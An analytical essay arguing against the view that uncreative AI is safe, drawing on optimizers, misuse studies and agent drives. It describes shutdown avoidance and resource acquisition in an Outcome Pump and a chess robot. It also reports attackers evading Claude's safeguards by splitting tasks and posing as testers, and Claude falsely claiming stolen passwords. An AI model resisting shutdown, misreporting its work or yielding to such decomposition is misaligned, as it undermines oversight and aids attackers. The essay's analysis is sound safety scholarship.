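Deutsch accepts that knowledge can do impressive things without anyone understanding it. In *AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he described a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf has never seen this pattern of trees, and it has to get round each one while closing in on an animal that is trying to escape. According to Deutsch, the wolf can do this because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge, in a program more sophisticated than anything in robotics at the time. But he said the hunt involves no creativity, because the next wolf has the same program and would do the same thing in the same circumstances. Telling a story about a wolf round a campfire takes much less programming, he said, but only people can do it.

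Patel objected that a cat will climb onto a worktop and jump on a door handle without having seen another cat do it, which looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch answered that the program for jumping on branches could easily work on handles too.

This answer protects the creativity claim but gives up much of the competence reading. Deutsch is saying that a program without creativity can cope with surroundings that neither it nor its ancestors ever met. He does think such programs have gaps. His example is a dog caught in a bush, which shakes itself until it gets free because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse in order to escape. But he adds that this move isn't especially complicated, and that evolution could easily have supplied it if dogs' ancestors had often got stuck. The gap therefore comes from the dog's evolutionary history and doesn't show a general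 limit on uncreative programs.

A critical rationalist could reasonably point out that people have beaten wolves, and in Britain killed every one. But wolves are an easier test than microbes, because they are large and breed slowly, and hunters had centuries to find out what the program in a wolf's genes could not handle.

### A fungus and the frogs

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It has no nervous system and no understanding of the animals it infects. It probably came from Asia, and human trade helped spread it around the world.

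Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated how many amphibian species a fungal disease had helped to drive into decline. They combined the Red List of threatened species with published studies and the judgement of amphibian experts from many countries. They attributed a species' decline to the disease if somebody had diagnosed fatal infections in the wild or, failing that, if the decline fitted the way the disease spreads. The disease, they found, had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 percent of all known amphibians. They classed 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. One fungus was responsible for all but one of the 501 declines. The losses peaked in the 1980s, but biologists did not discover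 this fungus until 1998.

The chytrid can drive a host species to extinction without dying out itself, because it infects many species and can persist in some of them, and in the environment, while it kills off others. A pathogen that could survive only in one species would die with its last host.

The count of at least 501 species is disputed. Lambert et al. (2020) could not reproduce the evidence ratings from the published data table. In the columns meant to record the evidence, 22 percent of the cells were blank or had no clear answer. When they rated the species from the table, more than half got a different rating, and many dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. Scheele et al. (2020) replied in their *Response to Comment* that those columns held only part of the evidence, and that the ratings also drew on 454 references and on experts' knowledge of particular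 species. They stood by their count.

Lambert et al. have the stronger case on transparency, because readers can't check a judgement whose grounds nobody wrote down. But both teams say the disease has "irrefutably" done harm. The argument here requires only that a process without explanatory knowledge can destroy whole species without intending to, and far fewer extinctions would be enough to show that.

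We can't generalize directly from frogs to people, because frogs have no science. They can't quarantine a pond or develop a treatment, and as a species they can only evolve resistance. Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery in 60 of the 292 surviving species with known trends, mostly small increases in single populations, and resistance may explain some of these recoveries. People do have science, but as of 2019 they had no proven way to control the disease in the wild. However, they have spent less on saving frogs than they would on saving themselves.

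The nearest comparison for people is the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions. Its victims were universal explainers with universities and laboratories, but many doctors blamed a bacterium, and researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. A critical rationalist can correctly say that the people of 1918 lacked the relevant knowledge but not the ability to create it. As with Deutsch's asteroid, however, that ability did not help them in time. Premise 4 is false as a general rule about uncreative processes, but it may still be true of AI if AI differs from a virus in ways that make it easier to stop.

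Time is one possible difference. Life has been evolving for about four billion years, and natural selection tests a design only through whether organisms live or die. Yudkowsky himself calls evolution stupid by human standards, because he thinks intelligence should mean optimization divided by the resources used, and engineers get results with far less time and material than evolution does.

Computers can try candidates much faster, but only if they can score them. In chess, the rules determine the score. To score a new drug, a program needs either experiments or a model of the body, and such models rely heavily on people's explanations. This dependence on experiments and explanations is the best argument that uncreative search will stall outside games and mathematics, and it fits Popper's view that data alone do not produce knowledge.

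But the argument does not always hold. Natural selection has no model of the world either, and it does not need one because organisms are tested in the world itself. A program that chooses what a website shows its visitors can be scored in much the same way, by their clicks, thousands of times a minute, and a program that trades in a market can be scored by its results there.

### The outcome pump

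Yudkowsky's thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a mindless optimizer called an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also express degrees of preference by making a reset less likely for better results.

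In Yudkowsky's example, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and he can't go in because he is in a wheelchair. The pump does not understand English, so he uses a photograph to pick her out and sets the device to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, which scores very well on the measure he entered. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would never consider either plan, so it does not occur to the user to forbid them. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the values by which the user would judge the outcome.

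The pump may not cause the explosion. Suppose that without it, firefighters would bring the mother out in one future in a hundred, and a gas main explosion would throw her clear in one in a million. A pump that merely resets until she is outside will almost always produce firefighters, since rescues are 10,000 times as common as explosions. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump's settings favour the greater distance it throws her by more than 10,000 to one. In Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, with the ordinary course of events as the baseline, the rescue takes about 7 bits and the explosion about 20. Weak optimization towards a badly chosen target mostly reaches it in ordinary ways, and bizarre ways become the most common as the optimization gets stronger. Critical rationalists could therefore accept the thought experiment and still argue for keeping optimizers weak.

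The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. It almost always resets any future in which the user presses the button, which should rule out any result he would hate. In the story, a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for the button. This happens because the pump discards the futures in which he presses the button and leaves those in which he can't, not because it wants to stop him. Agents may resist being switched off for a related reason, since being switched off would keep them from their goals, but the pump has no plan and no interest in its own survival.

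Any good language model can now infer that a person who wants his mother out of a fire wants her alive, so the story may seem dated to someone who uses a chatbot. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that he never meant to deny that an AI could understand this. He says the story is not literally about AI, and that its point is how much a wish would have to specify, not what a superintelligence could understand. That is a fair defence of the original essay, but it also means the story fits some systems better than others. *Value is complex and fragile* uses the pump to argue that people should not picture advanced AI as a super-butler that efficiently carries out requests. The butler is now often the better picture of a language model answering a request in English, while the pump better describes a search that maximises a fixed score, whatever else the system has learned about people.

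### What the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, who shares Deutsch's doubts about scaling, made the general point in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 comment for the website *Edge*. He wrote that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not the emergence of consciousness. Quality here means how well a decision serves the objective somebody has given the machine, so better decisions can make things worse if the objective is wrong.

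Russell points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables an optimizer controls, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values if that improves the score even slightly. Imagine a farm program that sets the amount of fertilizer to maximize the harvest. Each extra tonne adds a few kilograms of grain and poisons the river a little more, but the objective doesn't include the river. A farmer would stop at some point, but the program uses the highest amount allowed because each tonne still increases the harvest. Making the program more capable will not help, since a less capable one might fail to find the maximum and settle on a smaller amount.

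The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a real case from the stock market. US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes that afternoon. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on its shares. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. When the company had sold a similar number of contracts before, it had used some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the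 first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. There were few other buyers, so their programs traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the company's program responded by selling faster. The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes.

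Another program halted the fall. At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, suspended trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price steadied, then began to climb. Individual shares took longer to settle, partly because many trading firms' systems had paused and left almost nobody to buy. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

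The regulators' account is probably incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing huge orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. But his role does not change how the programs interacted.

The selling program was barely an optimizer, since it followed one simple rule. But the rule left out the price, and the price went to an extreme, much as one would expect from Russell's argument. None of the programs needed an explanation of anything. No firm designed its program to crash the market, and the harm came from how the programs interacted.

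Critical rationalists can also cite the episode as support for their view, because conjecture and criticism had produced a safeguard against spiraling prices. The safeguard worked, and the lasting damage was small. But it worked because its designers had foreseen this kind of failure. Nobody thought of a remedy between 2:41 and 2:45, so the episode doesn't show how quickly people can respond to a failure they haven't foreseen.

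### Deutsch and the arbitrage machine

In their interview, Patel gave Deutsch the related example of a deep learning program trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. The program would not be an AGI, but it would seem to be a very powerful AI.

Deutsch replied with the example of a "dumb arbitrage machine", which profits from price differences by searching for trades too complicated for anyone else to attempt. If the machine made its owner a fortune, he said, the power and the value would lie in the owner's idea of how to search. He considered AI irrelevant to this, because the owner would have made money by having an idea and carrying it out, just as someone could by inventing the paperclip.

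This is persuasive as an account of who deserves the credit, and Yudkowsky says something similar in *Measuring Optimization Power*. People who watch a simple program solve a thousand problems are only as impressed as they would be by someone writing it. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was a single piece of work for its programmers, but it still had to find good moves in every game.

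Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. They had written a method of search, and had to run it to learn which moves it would find. Similarly, the owner of the arbitrage machine does not know which trades it will make, and may learn of a disastrous one only afterwards. The owner had the idea and may be to blame for the result, but does not control it.

Even if Deutsch's answer is right, the machine could still be dangerous. He told Patel that someone who wants power might do better to invent a weapon. A landmine has no ideas of its own and only implements its inventor's, but it can kill people decades after the inventor has died.

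Patel then pointed out that newer systems start with much less of their makers' knowledge. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, began with the rules and learned by playing against itself. He suggested that if a nearly blank network learned to trade from financial history, the AI could fairly be said to have worked out the trades. Deutsch thought this was "possible in chess, but not in the economy", because most of the value in the economy comes from new knowledge, and arbitrage captures only some of that value. He argued that somebody has to think people would want a smartphone when almost everyone else expects it to fail, and that no AI short of an AGI could have that idea.

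Deutsch may be right about the smartphone, and making a trillion dollars through arbitrage is also implausible. An arbitrageur's purchases raise the low price and the sales lower the high one, so the difference shrinks with every trade. But this argument is about creating wealth, and harm doesn't require creating anything of value, as theft shows. The selling program of May 2010 helped disrupt the market without discovering anything about what people want. Deutsch's distinction between chess and the economy is therefore a reason to feel safe only from machines that would have to invent something like the smartphone to hurt people.

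### The safety inference under each reading

If creativity is judged by the process that produces a result, optimizers show that an uncreative system can still be dangerous. Natural selection is not creative in this sense, yet it has produced pathogens that killed tens of millions of people. Saying that an AI "only searches" puts it in the same class as evolution, which gives little reason to think it is safe.

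The novelty reading is a little better because it rules out harms that depend on a theory nobody has yet. It also gives some reason to expect a search to stall where only such a theory could distinguish good candidates from bad ones. But neither the influenza virus nor the trading programs needed a new theory, so this reading rules out only some of the danger.

The competence reading would offer the most safety, and it is roughly true of narrow optimizers. A chess engine can only choose chess moves, and the selling program could not get past a five-second pause. Premise 4 is usually right about such machines if people have a safeguard in place or enough time to devise one. But Deutsch's wolf shows why this doesn't extend to every system without creativity, since a rich enough program can handle a forest it has never seen.

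As another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed, even a brilliant machine can't affect the world if it has no connection to anything outside itself. The fungus spread through the animal trade, and the selling program was authorized to trade. An AI that searches for dangerous things does no harm until somebody uses what it finds or gives it the means to act.

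## Tools that help people do harm

The misuse argument starts with the people who want to kill a great many others. Most of them fail or never try, because they lack the skill or would need too many helpers. AI systems can supply some of the skill and labour, and any creative idea the plan needs can come from the person. More of these people will therefore succeed, and a single success could be a catastrophe.

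The machine needs no creativity or intent of its own, as Sonnie Bailey pointed out about pathogens. Premise 4 doesn't defeat the argument either, because Deutsch has in mind a contest where only one side is creative. Misuse involves creative people on both sides, so anyone who invents a countermeasure faces an opponent who can invent a way around it.

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much a lack of skill can limit the harm people do. In the early 1990s it had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on an enormous scale. But its attempts to spread biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, a toll far below that of a great pandemic or war.

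### Deutsch on the enemies of civilization

Deutsch accepts the first step of the argument, since he blames today's existential dangers on weapons held by the enemies of civilization. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, he also said that we are in serious danger from bad actors.

He also told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which he considers a remarkable success. In a world of eight billion people, that rate would give about 80 dangerous people. That is a small number if they have knives, but not if each of them can start an epidemic.

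Deutsch expects such people to gain more means of doing harm. He said that nuclear and biological weapons took the resources of quite rich states in the 1940s, but a country can now build nuclear weapons with a much smaller share of its wealth, and he expects the cost to keep falling. He thinks the nuclear weapons of Enlightenment countries provide decades of leeway, because a government that attacked America with germs would expect a nuclear reply. Eventually, he said, people will have to find a way to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors, "otherwise we're doomed".

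This kind of deterrence works on governments, which have territory to lose, but much less well on a few people whom nobody can identify. A cheap source of skill and labour would make the most difference to those people.

Pinker said that somebody might use AI to engineer a supervirus, and that nobody knows whether the people in white hats will outsmart the people in black hats. He then dismissed stories about AI that turns everyone into paperclips. Deutsch answered that he totally agreed, as long as they were talking about AI and not AGI. He may have been thinking mainly of the paperclips, but he didn't dispute the supervirus example.

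The best reply to the misuse argument is Deutsch's point that monomaniacs deal badly with unforeseen difficulties. Fanatics should therefore be bad at building weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo fits this well. But many of the difficulties that defeat a fanatic are unforeseen only by him. Experienced chemists or programmers have met them and often written about them. A language model can pass on what they wrote without creating any new explanation, so it can help the fanatic with the difficulties that Deutsch expects him to handle badly.

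### Known weapons and new ones

The most famous demonstration of AI's potential for misuse in chemistry is older than ChatGPT. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, used AI to look for new medicines. When a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak, its researchers Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins tried making their software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

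The system was simply an optimizer. The researchers thought of using it this way, and they changed only what it scored for.

Nobody made any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The toxicity figures were predictions, and Urbina and Ekins chose not to refine or test them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it could readily help people develop weapons. The episode is therefore evidence of how easily someone can turn a search towards harm, but it provides little evidence of how much closer that brings them to a weapon.

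Another critic questioned why anyone would want the list. In the subtitle of *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocks the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". That is a good reason not to worry much about new molecules, but it also counts against the safety inference. If existing weapons are enough for anyone who wants to do mass harm, an attacker doesn't need new ones, and a machine's inability to invent them doesn't protect anyone.

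The novelty reading of the creativity claim does rule out one kind of weapon. Deutsch gave Pinker the example of someone in 1900 who wanted a new source of electricity. Nobody then would have said that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. By the same reasoning, it would never have invented the atomic bomb. If AI is confined to existing theories, it will not invent a weapon based on physics or biology that nobody has thought of.

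But a weapon can be new without depending on a new theory. The molecules on the company's list were new in the same sense as a new arrangement of points in the plane. Chemists could describe all of them in existing terms, so the novelty reading doesn't rule them out.

A person can also supply the new theory and use AI for some of the work that follows. Physicists explained nuclear fission in early 1939, within weeks of its discovery. Building the bomb took another six years and more than 100,000 workers. AI can't mine uranium or pour concrete, but much of the work was calculation and design based on theory that physicists already had. If a hostile state made the conceptual breakthrough itself, an uncreative system could shorten the development that followed.

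### A trial with novices

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strongest in biology, where much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. Examples include keeping cells free of contamination and telling by eye whether they are healthy. People usually learn such skills by working beside someone who already has them. A chatbot that scores well on written questions may therefore be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

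*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with no teaching beyond safety and some advice on using language models. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

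The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. No single task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants either, though growing cells came close, with 69 percent of people succeeding with AI and 55 percent without.

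This null result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks. The result suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 percent probability of containing the true figure, is 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, which fits a modest benefit. Because the analysis was unplanned, it is better evidence against a huge effect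 than for a small one.

The participants' experience supports the point about tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who had AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week. The models often gave them wrong details, which a beginner has trouble spotting. But more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with the internet alone, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill.

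Real misuse is harder than the trial, which left out obstacles such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for later models. They also studied beginners. People with years of training can notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, and a state programme or a group like Aum Shinrikyo would have such people.

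### What a modest gain is worth

A gain of 1.4 times may sound too small to matter. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who attempt one multiplied by each person's chance of success:

expected successes = attempters × chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people attempt a certain kind of attack each decade and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one attack succeeds every 500 years. If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, one succeeds about every 360 years. Now suppose that 50,000 people attempt some easier crime each decade, again with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. On average, 50 succeed without AI and 70 succeed with it. The gain per person is the same, but in the second case it produces 20 more successful crimes every decade.

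So a modest gain matters most when many people are trying, but it can also matter when few are, if one success would do enough harm. If an attack of the first kind would kill ten million people, the extra 0.008 successes per decade would add 80,000 expected deaths per decade.

Deutsch would object to that calculation. He told Pinker that a number for the probability of doom describes only someone's state of mind, and that anyone who grants even a one-in-a-million chance has already lost the argument, because the other side will multiply it by an infinite loss. He is right that we can't learn how great the danger is from invented numbers. But nothing in the example is infinite, and whatever the true numbers are, the number of successes depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. So one thing we need to find out is how many people will try.

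The number of people who attempt an attack may itself depend on AI. If a tool makes an attack look feasible, people who would otherwise have given up on the idea may attempt it. If 200 people try instead of 20, with the same gain of 1.4 times, the expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.28, a fourteenfold increase. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues cannot measure this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants. AI could also reduce the number of attempts, because asking a company's chatbot for help with a weapon leaves a record, which might deter people who would have felt safe using a library.

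Companies do look at such records. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the users included state-backed research groups. Much legitimate research on dangerous diseases could also support a weapon, so the disclosure does not prove that anyone was building one. These users already had training, unlike the novices in the trial.

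### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, roughly separating known weapons from new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, defines the first, CB-1, as a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. The second, CB-2, concerns the development of novel weapons.

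During 2026 Anthropic began treating its strongest models as having passed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said the CB-2 verdict was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdicts on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

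These verdicts are consistent with the null result of the trial. Anthropic was judging newer models, and a company that "treats" a model as having a capability may be acting out of caution, without having shown that beginners can do more with it. Still, Anthropic has decided that it can no longer rely on its models being unhelpful to people who want to make known weapons, and it relies instead on filters and on checking who its users are.

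An obvious objection is that Anthropic evaluates its own models. It has incentives in both directions, since finding a model dangerous brings costly restrictions but also advertises how powerful the model is. Anthropic also defines the thresholds. The CB-2 threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the newer wording, which requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have met the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

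Outsiders can examine only what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the verdict that a later model had not reached CB-2. It noted that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from May, before Mythos 5 was released.

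Anthropic published some of the most damaging evidence about its own record in a risk report. Its bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the risk report, the company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Publishing this shows that Anthropic is not simply hiding bad news, but the disclosures also mean that the earlier verdict was too favourable and that a safeguard on which the argument for safety depends can be missing for most of a year.

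### Persuasion by volume

Propaganda and fraud don't require a laboratory, but they have always required labour because somebody has to talk to every target. AI removes much of that need. Until recently, it was uncertain whether AI could also match people who are good at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader by text, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

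The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. At full speed, it wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

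The AI beat some of the best debaters in the world by doing a large amount of work. A critical rationalist can say that it had no new ideas, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise. But the result is also a problem for critical rationalism, which relies on criticism to remove error. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that it had made things up. A person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has little time to criticise any of them.

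In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Humans no longer had a detectable effect on opinions, and neither AI nor humans detectably affected a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid to read what a stranger wrote, unlike most targets of propaganda.

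Getting from these results to harm on the scale of a world war would take several more steps. A two-point shift could decide a close election, and the effects of repeated conversations might add up, but nobody has shown that they do. For now, the experiments are better evidence that AI can replace skilled workers in a harmful enterprise than that persuasion alone could cause a catastrophe.

### Breaking into computers

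Computer crime is closest to the second case in the worked example. Many people attempt it, they can do it from home, and it doesn't require tacit laboratory skills. The need for these skills protects people from amateur biologists.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools and got into only a small number of the targets.

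The percentages are Anthropic's own, and a figure like 80 percent of an operation is hard to interpret, because one human decision may matter more than a thousand of Claude's. But the division of labour fits the misuse argument. The spies supplied the purpose and the trick that fooled the safeguards, and Claude did most of the routine work. Claude's errors also slowed the spies down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results.

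Defenders can use the same abilities. A program that finds a flaw in a browser helps whoever gets to the flaw first, but the browser's makers have an advantage because they can fix it for everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6 percent of 1,829 already published software flaws. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout the year to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find".

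This is the most encouraging evidence against the misuse argument, because it suggests that defenders can find and fix all the easy flaws. But Grinstead also said the new model roughly doubled the previous model's results on measures of discovery. So the earlier rounds had left many flaws that a stronger model could find, and an attacker with that model could have found them too.

To keep attackers from misusing its model, Anthropic blocks high-risk requests about computer security and most requests about biological research in the public version. Organisations have to apply for the version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says the latest public version blocks about 60 percent fewer security requests than the previous one, with equally robust safeguards. If so, the safeguards now block fewer legitimate users, but Help Net Security's report relies on Anthropic's own measurements. Such restrictions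 can also only delay misuse until somebody releases an equally capable model without them.

Defenders' advantage in software does not carry over easily to biology. Mozilla can fix a browser in days and send the fix to every user overnight. To protect people from a disease, defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it, and persuade people to take it while the disease spreads. Success in defending Firefox is therefore weak evidence that defenders could keep up with an epidemic.

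The espionage campaign still needed people at the important moments. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported on how far a model could get without them. It tests models on simulated company networks, known as ranges, which the AI has to break into and take full control of. One range has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22.

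The result shows that a system can carry out a long attack after a person has given it only the goal, so the person in the misuse argument may have very little left to do. It leaves open whether the model could take over a well-protected company, because the range had no defenders watching for intruders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

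## Agents that pursue goals without being persons

Claude Mythos Preview took control of the AI Security Institute's simulated network after people gave it only a goal. A critical rationalist may object that a program without creativity has no goals, and that what we call its goals are what its users want. Defining goals by behaviour resolves much of this dispute.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. When nothing is in the way, the filings fly straight to the magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it, but Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet or finds another way round.

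A system pursues a goal to the extent that it reaches the same result from different starting points and takes another route when something blocks the first. This definition doesn't require wants or feelings, and it allows for degrees. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 10 or 15, but if somebody leaves a window open, it can only keep the boiler running. Deutsch's wolf pursues its goals to a much greater degree, because it can get round every tree in an unfamiliar forest.

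An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. Most of today's agents are language models running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action. Ordinary software carries out the action, perhaps by running a program or opening a web page, and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or uses up its budget. If an action fails, the failure appears in the record, so the model can try something else.

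### The thermostat

In the dialogue Walker hosted, Deutsch told Pinker that the most plausible AI catastrophe was a revolt by enslaved AGIs. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. He followed David Hume in treating a system's goals as independent of its intelligence, so a machine could look for new melodies or cures without wanting freedom. Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a machine general. He said people can build a very powerful computer that does only one thing, or ten things, but "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient."

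Pinker could see why a creative machine would need unlimited knowledge, but not why it would need unlimited goals. When Deutsch said that goals are a matter of morality, Pinker offered the thermostat as a counterexample. He meant only that a system with a goal works to reduce the difference between its present state and a target state. Deutsch replied that this was "an example of a non-creative system."

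Deutsch was defending his view of creativity, but his answer also matters for the safety inference. If a system without creativity can have a goal in Pinker's sense, the creativity claim doesn't rule out agents.

Deutsch has a reason to expect such systems to get stuck. A creative machine looking for a new source of electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight. To choose well, he said, it would need values it could change as it went along. A machine with fixed values would eventually try everything those values led it to try and reach a dead end.

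This may well be true of a project that takes a century and ends with nuclear power. But an agent instructed to break into a network can do so without revising its values. Even an agent that would eventually reach a dead end could do its damage first.

Pinker concluded that people should build AI as tools rather than agents. Companies have built agents anyway, because a machine that waits for a person to approve every step saves much less labour.

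### Different goals, same subgoals

An agent can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It wins no games while it is off, so if it ranks plans only by the games they win, plans that keep it running will rank higher. Plans that get it more computers will also rank higher, because more computers help it find better moves. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them.

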